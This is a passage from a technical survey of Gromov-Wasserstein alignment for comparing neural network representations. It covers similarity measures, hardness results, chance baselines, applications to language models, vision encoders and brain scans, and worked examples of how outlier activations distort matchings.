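| Linear CKA | Yes | Rotation, reflection, shift, scaling | No | Nothing to optimise |
| RSA (rank correlation of Euclidean distances) | Yes | Any change that keeps the order of the distances | No | Nothing to optimise |
| Procrustes | Yes | Rotation, reflection, shift, scaling | No, only a rotation | Closed formula |
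| Mutual nearest neighbours | Yes | Any change that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours | No | Nothing to optimise |
| TSI and QSI | Yes | Any change that keeps the order of the distances | No | Nothing to optimise |
| Soft matching | Yes | Reordering of neurons, shift, scaling | Yes, of neurons | Exact, by linear programming |
| GW | No | Rotation, reflection, shift, reordering of inputs | Yes, of inputs | NP-hard, so solvers usually settle for a local optimum |

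The entries for RSA depend on the dissimilarity measure. Klabunde and colleagues note that RSA's inventors used the correlation between two activation vectors, which a rotation can change.

None of these measures is invariant to every invertible linear map, although the next layer of a network could undo such a map. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this invariance would be useless for wide layers. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the activations are linearly independent, the score would be the same whatever the layer represents.

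Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026), in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*, gave what they believe is the first correct proof that GW is NP-hard. The proof covers every exponent p ≥ 1, even when the two sets have the same number of points and all points have equal mass. Earlier claims of hardness relied on GW's link to the quadratic assignment problem, but a problem can be hard in general and still be easy in the special cases that arise from distances.

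Soh (2026), in *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, gives a simpler hardness proof for squared distances and p = 2. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a classic hard problem that asks whether a graph contains a round trip visiting every vertex exactly once. The first point cloud is a ring, with a squared distance of 1 between neighbours and 2 between all other pairs. The second has one point per vertex of the graph, with a squared distance slightly below 2 between connected vertices and exactly 2 otherwise. The best matching maps as many neighbouring pairs on the ring as possible to connected pairs in the graph, so the GW distance can be used to determine whether the round trip exists. Both clouds can be placed in Euclidean space, where activations also lie.

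These are worst-case results, so a particular pair of networks may be easy to match. Soh notes that slower solvers based on semidefinite relaxations often find the global optimum and can prove that it is optimal.

CKA avoids this difficulty only because the user supplies the pairing. *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), which matches images to texts without paired examples, shows that finding the best pairing is a quadratic assignment problem whether pairings are scored by CKA, mutual nearest neighbours or GW.

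### When ordinary transport is enough

If both networks process the same inputs, the pairing is known and GW is unnecessary for a similarity score, though it can still serve as a cross-check. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares a network's layers using both GW and CKA, and finds that the GW distance is low where CKA is high. It keeps CKA as its main measure because CKA has an exact reference value for the quantity under study, and no such value is known for GW.

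Matching neurons or features does not require GW either, as long as we can compute a cost for each possible pair directly. For example, we can match the latents of two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer this way. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A latent is one of these directions, together with the rule for how strongly it is active. Training from different random starts can give the two autoencoders different latents, but their directions are in the same space and they process the same activations, so we can compare any pair of latents directly.

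*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) matches SAE latents by ordinary entropic transport. The cost of matching two latents is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the mean product of their activations divided by the square root of the product of their mean squared activations. This cost is 0 for latents that always fire in proportion and 2 for latents that never fire together. Each latent's mass is proportional to its mean squared activation, called its energy.

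They first trained five autoencoders with 64 latents each on a tiny language model that writes children's stories. The average transport cost between two autoencoders was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families. This gap is small, but it had the same sign for all 190 pairs in a larger set of 20 autoencoders. With equal masses instead of energies, the gap was not clearly distinguishable from zero. It also did not generalise to three larger models, where, with ten autoencoders on each, the confidence intervals for the gap all included zero.

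A more consistent result is that latents that contribute little to the activations account for a disproportionate share of the disagreement between autoencoders. On the larger models, the weak latents that carried about 10 percent of the energy accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the cost, while the strong latents that carried half the energy accounted for 16 to 29 percent.

The matching also shows when a correspondence is lopsided. In one pair of autoencoders, a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad" sent 99 percent of its mass to a similar latent, but that mass made up only 55 percent of what the second latent received.

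The user still has to choose a direct cost, and that choice can determine the result. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even when both autoencoders reconstruct the activations exactly.

Ordinary transport can also match whole networks. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, first use soft matching to match the neurons of each layer in one network to those of each layer in the other. This gives a cost for each pair of layers, and a second transport problem uses these costs to match the layers. All layers in a network have equal mass, so one layer of a shallow network can spread its mass over several layers of a deeper one. The ICLR 2026 version, *Representational Alignment Across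 Model Layers and Brain Regions with Hierarchical Optimal Transport*, renames the method.

In Llama and Qwen language models, early layers matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, although the method doesn't require this. Matching each layer separately to its best partner produced a much noisier pattern. Shah and Khosla then used the matchings to predict one network's activations from the other's on unseen prompts. For the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.558 with their method and 0.505 with separate matching.

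However, a control that shuffled the layer matching at random scored 0.510. Across all six pairs of models, the unshuffled matching beat this control by only 0.009 to 0.048, and the control beat separate matching in four pairs. Much of the improvement over separate matching may therefore come from combining several layers, regardless of which ones. The orderly layer matchings are better evidence of a real correspondence than the prediction scores.

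### What unrelated networks would score

To interpret a similarity score, we need to know what two unrelated networks would score. For linear CKA, this baseline can be high. If two networks with d neurons each produce independent Gaussian noise on n inputs, their CKA is about d/(n + d). That is close to 0 when inputs greatly outnumber neurons, 0.5 when the numbers are equal, and 0.89 when there are eight times as many neurons as inputs. The baseline for mutual nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs and does not depend on width. TSI and QSI have a baseline of ½ for any width and number of inputs if ties are rare.

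*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows how much chance similarity can matter. The hypothesis, from 2024, holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some networks process images and others text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores rise with model size. But larger models have wider layers, which raises the baseline of CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more pairs.

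To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues estimate what chance produces by repeatedly shuffling one network's inputs, using the same shuffle for all its layers each time, and recomputing the best score. They take roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as the new zero and rescale so that a perfect score remains 1. If that percentile is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

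Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with accompanying texts. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its linear CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on how far apart they are, a claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

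If they are right, images and texts may share less structure that GW can use than neighbour scores suggest, because GW relies on the sizes of distances. Shuffling one network's inputs doesn't change the GW distance, so it needs a baseline other than shuffling. A small GW distance doesn't prove that two representations are related. In a space with many dimensions, the distances between random points are all nearly equal, so two unrelated clouds of the same scale can have a GW distance that is small compared with the distances within each cloud. The share of true pairs that the matching recovers is easier to interpret, because its chance level doesn't depend on the width of the layers.

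## What has Gromov-Wasserstein alignment shown about neural networks so far?

Most applications of GW to neural networks use the distance as a similarity score. Few check the matching against the true pairs, although these are known in nearly all applications because the representations come from the same inputs. We therefore know more about whether the distance is useful than about whether two networks share enough geometry to recover the pairs without being given them.

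### Words, colours and objects

An early application was to word embeddings, in which each word is a vector and words with similar uses have nearby vectors. Embeddings trained separately on English and French have no common coordinate system, but "dog" should be about as far from "cat" in one as "chien" is from "chat" in the other. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) used this regularity to align the embeddings of different languages without known translations. Because the points are words, a bilingual dictionary can supply the true pairs for checking the alignment.

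Masafumi Oizumi and his co-workers used the method to compare neural networks with people. In *Gromov-Wasserstein Unsupervised Alignment Reveals Structural Correspondences* (2024), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compared how humans and large language models arrange colours by similarity, and found that the two structures correspond. The study of fine- and coarse-grained correspondences mentioned earlier compares humans with image networks in the same way, using objects. Takeda, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) have since released a toolbox for such comparisons, in *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience*.

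A blind GW matching can reveal a difference that RSA can miss. Suppose a person and a network both sort objects into ten tight, well-separated categories, but arrange the objects within each category in unrelated ways. Distances between categories dominate the correlation, so RSA will be close to 1. The GW matching can get the categories right, but it will pair individual objects within them no better than chance.

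### Layers of one network

GW can also compare the layers of a single network. In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) look for groups of layers that perform one function together. They expect GW distances to be small within such a group and large across its boundary. The points being matched are inputs, since the formula matches n examples to n examples and the plots show matchings of reviews, although one passage describes the points as the dimensions of a representation. They compute GW with the conditional gradient solver from the Python Optimal Transport library.

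Gao and colleagues' clearest test uses a small transformer in which they chose what each block computes. Its three blocks compute three results in turn from whole numbers a and b between 0 and 58: c₁ = (a + b) mod 59, c₂ = (c₁ + b) mod 31 and c = (c₂ + b) mod 17, where "mod" gives the remainder after division. For a = 50 and b = 20, the results are 11, 0 and 3. The team trained the blocks one at a time, so they knew that the first block produces c₁ and the second produces c₂.

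They then measured the GW distance from each result to the activations at 93 places in the network, using 1,000 inputs. The output of the first block was closest to c₁, at 0.02, and the output of the second was closest to c₂, at 0.03. For c, nine places tied for closest at about 0.04, including the outputs of the second and third blocks. Linear probes, which predict a result from the activations by linear regression, narrowed c down to two places but left 22 tied for c₁ and 22 for c₂.

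The evidence is weaker when there is no known result to check GW against. The distances among the 93 places form three main groups, and Gao and colleagues point out that the network also learned three functions. But each block contains 31 of the places, and the largest group covers roughly places 20 to 44 and 52 to 72. If the numbering follows the order of the network, that group includes parts of all three blocks.

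Gao and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model with 12 blocks, before and after fine-tuning it to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 49 to 98 percent. The blocks hardly differed before fine-tuning, but afterwards, clustering them by GW distance separated blocks 1 to 8 from blocks 9 to 12. This boundary has some practical meaning, since fine-tuning only blocks 9 to 12 instead of 8 to 12 lowered accuracy by just 0.04 percent.

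However, finding this boundary may not require a matching. CKA showed similar groups, though with more variation inside them. Even the distribution of distances between reviews changes at the same point. Before fine-tuning, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of consecutive blocks never exceeded 0.11. After fine-tuning, it reached 1.58 at block 9.

The matchings look less successful. Gao and colleagues plotted them for a batch of 16 reviews and five random pairs of layers, and found one-to-one pairings that did not pair every review with itself. They take this as a reason to prefer GW to measures that assume a fixed pairing. But the 16 reviews are the same in both layers, so GW did not fully recover the true pairs. Either a wrong pairing has less distortion than the right one, or the solver stopped at a local minimum.

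The geometry may well have changed that much. For three of the reviews, Gao and colleagues compared the five nearest neighbours at the start of the network with those after each block. They report an average overlap of 0.26 to 0.27, which seems to include the starting point's perfect overlap with itself. Without that, the average is about 0.2, close to the 0.21 expected from random neighbours among 16 reviews. But they took the neighbours from two-dimensional plots, and reducing the activations to two dimensions can itself change which reviews are neighbours.

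*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* applies GW to the layers of three language models. Each point is one of 256 text passages, represented by its activations averaged over tokens. The distances are Euclidean, divided by their mean, and the solver is again conditional gradient. The table gives rank correlations over all pairs of layers within each model.

| Correlation between | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
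|---|---|---|---|
| GW and CKA | −0.86 | −0.68 | −0.47 |
| GW and number of layers apart | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| CKA and number of layers apart | −0.48 | −0.89 | −0.82 |

The first row would show −1 if the two measures ranked the pairs of layers identically. Pythia's value is fairly close to that, but in OLMo the rankings differ considerably, and CKA depends much more closely than GW on how many layers apart the two layers are.

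Such disagreement can come from the geometry or from the solver. To tell which, a researcher can compute the GW objective for the known matching, which pairs every passage with itself, and compare it with the value the solver returns. If the solver's value is higher, it has missed a better matching; if it is lower, a different pairing fits the geometry better. The description of the 256-passage comparison does not mention this check.

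### Choosing a vision encoder

A vision-language model connects a vision encoder, which turns images into vectors, to a language model through a small network called a projector. Training one combination takes about 68 GPU-hours. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, propose choosing the encoder beforehand with a GW calculation that takes about a minute.

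The points are 1,000 images in the encoder and their 1,000 texts in the language model. The distance between two points is the angle between their activations. Li and colleagues rescale one network's distances so that both networks have the same median distance, and average the absolute distortions (p = 1). They compute the GW distance with a conditional gradient solver and pick the encoder with the smallest one.

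The method was tested on vision-language models trained with 18 encoders, eight large and ten small. There were three setups: one with the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, one with Llama-3.1-8B, and one with Qwen again but different data for the projector. Across the three setups and two size groups, GW picked the best encoder in all six cases. Choosing by the encoder's image-classification accuracy found the best one in three cases. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for correlated combinations of the two networks' neurons, found it in one, while RSA and mutual nearest neighbours never did. Among the large encoders for Qwen, the one GW chose averaged 66.4 points on the benchmarks, compared with 64.6 for the one chosen by accuracy and 60.2 for the worst.

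The six successes are not independent, because the encoders rank similarly under both language models. The correlations are also less decisive. Over the 14 encoders with a known classification accuracy, the correlation with final performance was 0.66 for GW, 0.48 for RSA and 0.46 for accuracy. With so few encoders, the 95 percent confidence interval for the GW correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.88 and includes the other two values. Mutual nearest neighbours had a correlation of 0.61, but in the wrong direction, because more similar encoders performed worse.

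Li and colleagues argue that GW benefits from being able to match an image to a text other than its own, because an image and its own text may carry different information. They do not report how many images GW matched to their own texts. If it matched few, the score may depend on some overall property of the encoder, such as how widely its distances vary, rather than on agreement about particular images.

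Their theorem also depends on the matching. It limits how much the best possible projector has to stretch distances:

L ≤ 1 + (2ρ + GW∞) / r.

L is the largest factor by which the projector stretches the distance between two images, and r is the smallest distance between any two images. GW∞ is a version of the GW distance that counts only the largest distortion, and ρ is the projector's largest error on the pairs that GW∞ matches. If those pairs are wrong, ρ can be large even for a projector that sends every image to its own text. If two images are nearly identical, r is tiny and the limit is very loose. The experiments also use the average distortion, which can be small when GW∞ is large.

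*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares successive releases of language models by their outputs instead of their activations. The points are embeddings of the models' responses to 256 prompts, a subsample chosen because the full distance matrices would take too much computation. GW is one of several measures the paper uses, and another averages the distance between two models' responses to the same prompt.

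### A language model and six brains

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compares the language model OPT-2.7b with six adults who read the same 243 sentences in a brain scanner. Each point is a sentence, and the distance between two points is based on the correlation between the responses to those sentences. The distances are divided by their mean. Parra computed the GW distance and CKA between each participant's brain responses and each layer's activations.

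The GW distance fell steadily towards the later layers, while CKA rose to between 0.61 and 0.87. Parra then removed the model's positional encodings, the vectors that carry information about word order. Without them, the GW distance spiked in the middle layers and CKA dropped to between 0.25 and 0.37 around layers 20 to 25, so both measures responded to the loss of word order.

Parra concludes that GW independently proves that the model and the brain represent language similarly, but the paper's own regression gives less support to the claim of independence. The regression relates GW, CKA and the brain score, which is based on how well a layer's activations predict the scans. The coefficient for CKA was significant, but the one for GW was not (p = 0.1).

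The GW distances also lack a baseline. Parra's control models, trained on protein sequences, had brain scores of at most 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the weakest language model. But Parra applied the GW analysis only to OPT-2.7b, the model with the highest brain score, so we cannot tell how large the distance to an unrelated network would be. Parra also does not report whether the matching paired each sentence with itself.

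### Recovering the true pairs

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* does score the matching. The points in its clouds are a vision transformer's activations for pictures from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Its solver trains two small networks to map both clouds into a shared space, where a single ordinary transport problem gives the matching. In one experiment, the second cloud is a rotated copy of the first. Both the new solver and the standard entropic one matched over 99 percent of the pictures to a picture of the same class, where chance is about 1 percent. The standard solver ran out of memory above 25,000 pictures, while the new one handled 45,000 after training on 200.

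A rotated copy has exactly the same distances as the original, so this result tests the solver, not whether networks agree. A second experiment is a little harder because the second cloud comes from resized versions of the pictures. The learned solver still worked well after training on 1,000 unpaired activations, but the standard solver did worse. Neither experiment aligns two networks trained separately on different data or with different architectures.

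The best evidence that separately trained networks can be aligned blindly comes from a method that competes with GW. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) look for a rotation that maps one network's cloud of activations onto the other's. They scale every activation to length 1 and maximise the average of exp(−θᵢⱼ²/2σ²), where θᵢⱼ is the angle between activation i after the rotation and activation j of the other network. They lower σ from about 4 to about 0.1, which shifts the objective from rewarding rough overlap of the two clouds to rewarding close matches between points. Unlike GW, the method needs layers of equal width.

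Model stitching tests a rotation by passing the output of one network's early layers through it into the other network's late layers, then measuring how well the combined network classifies images. The networks were trained in pairs with identical architectures, and each pair was aligned using 1,024 images. The table compares the paper's method with a Procrustes rotation fitted using all the correct matches between the two networks' activations, and with Latent Functional Maps, which can also work without those matches.

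| Dataset | Procrustes, all pairs known | Rotation found without pairs | Latent Functional Maps without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 96.8% | 96.6% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 73.5% | 72.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 34.5% | 31.2% | 1.4% |

For these networks, the shape of the cloud alone is enough to find a nearly correct rotation. This is encouraging for GW, which relies on the same kind of information, but Narayanaswamy and colleagues report no results for GW itself. Stitching can also work well when the classes line up but the individual images do not. The researchers often still needed some known pairs for word embeddings and for CLIP, a network trained on images and text together.

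They also trained a network on MNIST without the digit 0 and aligned it with one trained on all ten digits. The zeros had much less affinity to the other network's activations than the remaining digits did. In a full GW matching, every zero would still have to be matched.

### Restarts, failed matchings and outliers

| Study | Compares | Points | Check on the matching | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
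| Gao and colleagues | Layers of one network | Up to 1,000 inputs | Plots for 16 reviews | None described |
| *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* | Layers of one network, for three models | 256 passages | None described | None described |
| Li and colleagues | Vision encoder and language model | 1,000 images and texts | None described | None described |
| Parra | Language model and brains | 243 sentences | None described | None described |
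| *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* | Two versions of the same activations | Up to 45,000 images | Share matched to the right class | 20 runs, on cell data |
| Narayanaswamy and colleagues (not GW) | Separately trained classifiers | 1,024 images | Stitching accuracy | 50 |

Researchers who repeated their runs found failures. The repeated runs in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* matched two kinds of measurement taken from the same biological cells. Most of the 20 random starts gave an accurate or nearly accurate matching, but others consistently swapped two types of cell because the point clouds are nearly symmetric. Starting with a high temperature τ and lowering it gradually almost eliminated the differences between runs.

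Narayanaswamy and colleagues call their method highly unstable because small changes to its settings can have large, unexplained effects. They handle this by keeping the restart with the highest objective value. When they checked this approach, high objective values went with high stitching accuracy at σ of about 0.2, but with a larger σ, a rotation could have a high objective value and still be wrong. Finding a decent alignment takes about an hour.

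They also ran the only deliberate contamination test among these studies, though it contaminated the known pairs, not the activations. On MNIST, they supplied known pairs as hints and replaced up to 85 percent of them with pairs from different classes, which barely changed the stitching accuracy. But the method reaches 96.6 percent on MNIST without hints, so it may not have used the bad pairs.

None of the GW studies describes a test with contaminated activations, though some of their choices affect how much an outlier matters. Li and colleagues use angles, which do not depend on an activation's length, and rescale by the median distance, which one outlier can hardly change. Dividing by the mean distance is riskier. If one of 256 passages is 100 times as far from the others as they typically are from one another, the mean rises by 77 percent, and dividing by it shrinks the distances among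 the other passages to 56 percent of what they would be without the outlier.

Language models produce such extreme activations, often at the first token. According to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, the first token's activation reaches about 310 times the normal length in Llama-3.1-8B and 42 times in Pythia-410M, but only 1.5 times in OLMo-2-7B. The GW comparison uses these three models, and its average activation for each passage includes the first token.

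A control in the same work indicates how much this can affect CKA. The work's main measure, effective depth, uses CKA to estimate how many distinct states a model's layers pass through. It usually falls short of the value expected if every layer made an unrelated change. Scaling each token's activation to length 1 before averaging widened that shortfall from 24 to 41 percent in Llama and from 24 to 38 percent in Pythia. In OLMo, which has no extreme first token, the shortfall stayed at 41 percent. The work reports no comparable control for the GW distances.

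## How do outlying activations distort the alignment?

A full matching assigns every activation a partner, however far it lies from the others. One distant activation can therefore inflate the GW distance without limit. It can also take the partner of an uncontaminated activation.

### The distance grows without limit

Suppose all of one network's activations lie at a single point. In the other network, a fraction 1 − ε of the mass lies at a single point and the remaining ε lies at distance a from it. Only one matching exists here, because the first network has only one place to match to. If we draw two cells from it at random, the probability that exactly one of them involves the outlying mass is 2ε(1 − ε). In that case the distance is 0 in the first network and a in the second, and in all other cases it is 0 in both. With squared distances (p = q = 2), this gives

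GW = √(2ε(1 − ε)) · a².

For ε = 0.01, the GW distance is about 14 at a = 10 and about 1,407 at a = 100. The outlier's distance matters much more than its mass. One activation in a million at distance 100 raises the GW distance about as much as 1 percent of the activations at distance 10. With plain distances (q = 1), a replaces a² in the formula, so the GW distance grows more slowly but still without limit.

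Gong and colleagues take any cloud of activations and compare it with a copy in which a fraction ε of the mass has moved to a single distant point. As that point moves away, the GW distance goes to infinity, although the distance from the cloud to itself is 0. No matching can prevent this. Mémoli's lower limit on the GW distance is the gap between the typical distances within each cloud, which grows without bound whatever the matching.

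### The matching can fail before the distance looks wrong

Take the two triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5 again. In network A, d(1,2) = 3, d(2,3) = 4 and d(1,3) = 5. In network B, d(a,b) = 5, d(b,c) = 3 and d(a,c) = 4. The correct matching is 1-b, 2-c, 3-a. Now add a fourth input, which network B represents by an ordinary point d, 2.5 from each of the other three. Network A represents it by an outlier, point 4, 100 from each of the others.

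All masses are now 1/4, so we add the squared distortions over the six pairs of points and divide by 8 (p = 2, q = 1). The table compares the correct matching with the one that has the lowest total distortion, which sends 4 to a and 2 to d.

| | Correct matching (4-d) | Cheapest matching (4-a, 2-d) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that include point 4 | 3 × 97.5² = 28,518.75 | 95² + 96² + 97.5² = 27,747.25 |
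| Pairs among points 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.5² + 1.5² + 2² = 6.5 |
| Cost | 3,564.8 | 3,469.2 |

Points 1 and 3 can be matched to b and c in either order, with the same objective value. One order keeps the correct pair 1-b and the other keeps none, so the alignment loses at least two of the three correct pairs. Splitting the mass can't lower the objective value, because the distances are Euclidean.

When the outlier's distance of 100 is matched with a distance b in the other network, the squared distortion is (100 − b)² = 10,000 − 200b + b². Each extra unit of b reduces this by almost 200, while the mistakes among the ordinary points add only 6.5 in total. The matching with the lowest total distortion therefore pairs the outlier with the point farthest from the others. In network B that point is a, whose distances to the other points add up to 11.5, compared with 7.5 for the true partner d.

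An outlier does not have to be extreme to cause this. The next table shows the best matching at each step as point 4 moves gradually away from the others.

| Distance of point 4 from the rest | Cheapest matching | Correct pairs kept, out of three | GW distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4-d, with 1-b, 2-c, 3-a | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4-d, with 1-b, 2-c, 3-a | 3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 4-c, 2-d, with 1 and 3 sent to a and b | 2 or 0 | 0.85 |
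| 10 | 4-a, 2-d, with 1 and 3 sent to b and c | 1 or 0 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 4-a, 2-d, with 1 and 3 sent to b and c | 1 or 0 | 58.9 |
| 1,000 | 4-a, 2-d, with 1 and 3 sent to b and c | 1 or 0 | 610 |

The correct matching stops being optimal when the outlier reaches a distance of 3.75, which is less than the longest side of the triangle, so a modest GW distance is no evidence that the matching is correct. Beyond a distance of 5, the best matching no longer changes while the GW distance keeps growing, so a very large GW distance does not mean that the matching is worse than it would be with a milder outlier.

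The standard solver makes the same mistake in its first step. From the spread-out starting table, it pairs points in order of their average distance to the rest of their own cloud. That order is now 4, 3, 1, 2 in network A and a, b, c, d in network B, so the solver returns 4-a, 3-b, 1-c, 2-d, and all four pairs are wrong. This is one of the two matchings with the lowest objective value, so restarts cannot find a lower one.

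The example exaggerates the damage in one respect, because a quarter of network A's points are outliers. With 1,000 points and one outlier, the matching can pair the outlier with the most remote point in the other network and pair the two leftover points with each other. That breaks only one correct pair besides the outlier's own. Whether the other pairs stay correct depends on how distinctive the rest of the geometry is.

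The solver's first step is more sensitive to outliers. An outlier can have the highest average distance in one network while its true partner ranks near the middle in the other. About 500 points then shift one place in the ranking relative to their partners. Later steps may correct these pairs, but the solver can also stop at a local minimum first.

All of this assumes the input is an outlier in only one network. If point d were 60 from the other points in network B, the correct matching would cost 600, giving a GW distance of 24.5, and would still have the lowest cost. GW alignment tends to pair two outliers from the same input even if one is much further out, so every pair can be correct while the distance is badly inflated.

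### Rescaling can make it worse

In the example with point 4 at distance 100, dividing each network's distances by its largest distance shrinks the sides of triangle A to 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and those of triangle B to 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The correct matching then has a cost of 0.319, while the lowest-cost matching has a cost of 0.128. Rescaling therefore raises the correct matching's cost from 3 percent above the minimum to two and a half times the minimum.

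Rescaling also removes most of the information about the ordinary points. Once point 4 is matched to a, the six ways of matching the other three points all give objective values between 0.1281 and 0.1286. An entropic solver with a temperature τ of 0.1 cannot resolve such small differences, so it gives points 1, 2 and 3 nearly identical rows in the matching table.

Dividing by the median distance avoids this problem at moderate levels of contamination. If a fraction ε of the activations are outliers, the share of pairs that include at least one is 1 − (1 − ε)², or about 2 percent for ε = 0.01. Outliers appear in more than half of all pairs only when ε exceeds 29 percent. Dividing by the median therefore preserves the scale of the ordinary distances, but the outliers stay as far away as before and still inflate the GW distance. Limiting their influence requires changing the matching problem,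 such as by leaving some of the mass unmatched.

### Extreme activations in language models

Large language models produce extreme activations even without corrupted input or tampering. Researchers distinguish two kinds. Massive activations are huge values in a few coordinates at particular tokens, so they turn individual points into outliers. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is extreme for most inputs, so it affects the whole point cloud.

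*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. The paper reports measurements from five models, averaged over 100 text samples. The largest values all occurred at the first token. The table gives the two largest values in the early layers and the length the activation would have if all its other coordinates were zero.

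| Model | Largest value | Second largest | Length from these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −300.5 | −274.8 | 407 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −328.3 | −303.3 | 447 |
| GPT-2 | −449.8 | −389.0 | 595 |
| Llama-2-13B | −1,211 | −708 | 1,403 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −9,057 | −5,757 | 10,732 |

GW compares sizes, so it matters how far out each model's outliers are. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both have an extreme first token, so a matching will tend to pair the two, but one is about 26 times as far out as the other. Without rescaling, that difference alone can dominate the GW distance. Comparing either model with OLMo-2-7B, which has no extreme first token, is closer to the triangle example, because only one of the two networks has an outlier.

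Leaving out the first token removes the most obvious outliers but perhaps not all of them. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found extreme values, defined as more than 1,000 times the mean magnitude, at tokens with little meaning of their own, such as full stops. In Llama-2-7B, these outliers appeared in early layers, persisted through the middle layers and faded towards the end, always in the same few coordinates. The model removes them by adding values of the opposite sign, and the cancellation can be almost exact. In Llama-3.1-8B, Raman and colleagues measured an addition of −300.5 to one coordinate near the start of the network and +299.8 to the same coordinate near the end.

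The choice of tokens can determine whether a cloud contains an outlier. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded activations at chosen words within sentences. The largest values were only 30 to 40 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, a handful of directions accounted for 90 to 95 percent of the variance in the middle layers, so distances in those layers mostly reflect these few directions.

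Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, and the first is 300 times as far from the others as they typically are from one another. Only 2 percent of the pairs include that token, but they account for 99.9 percent of the mean squared distance.

Many studies average a passage's tokens into a single point, which hides the outlier but still lets it shift the average. Massive activations have almost the same value in every passage. If the first token's activation has 300 times the normal norm, it shifts the average of a 50-token passage by 6 times the normal norm and that of a 100-token passage by 3 times. Two passages on the same subject can then lie 3 normal norms apart only because one has more tokens. If all passages have the same number of tokens, the shift is the same for each and cancels out of the distances.

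### Outlier dimensions

Comparing final layers avoids most massive activations, but outlier dimensions are most common there. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layers of eight models on 50,000 text fragments. They call a value extreme if its magnitude is in the layer's top 1 percent, and they call a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median value is extreme. The z-score in the table is how many standard deviations these dimensions are above the layer's mean magnitude, on average. The last two columns show the model's next-token accuracy before and after Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero.

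| Model | Outlier dimensions | z-score | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 9.6 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 10.8 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

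Outlier dimensions make up at most about 1 percent of the 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates in these layers. In most of the models, they help predict common words such as "the", so deleting them before a comparison would discard something the network uses.

The effect of outlying activations on a comparison depends on the choice of distance. A coordinate that is large but constant does not affect Euclidean distances, because it cancels when we subtract one activation from another, but a coordinate that varies a lot can dominate them. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, one whose standard deviation is 64 times that of each of the others accounts for about half of the mean squared distance.

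Cosine similarity has a different weakness. Scaling every activation to length 1 keeps all distances at or below 2, so no single token can lie far from the others. But if one constant coordinate accounts for 90 percent of every activation's squared length, the cosine between any two activations is 0.9 plus a tenth of the cosine between their remaining coordinates. Two activations whose remaining coordinates are orthogonal therefore have a similarity of 0.9.

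### How much the measured similarity changes without them

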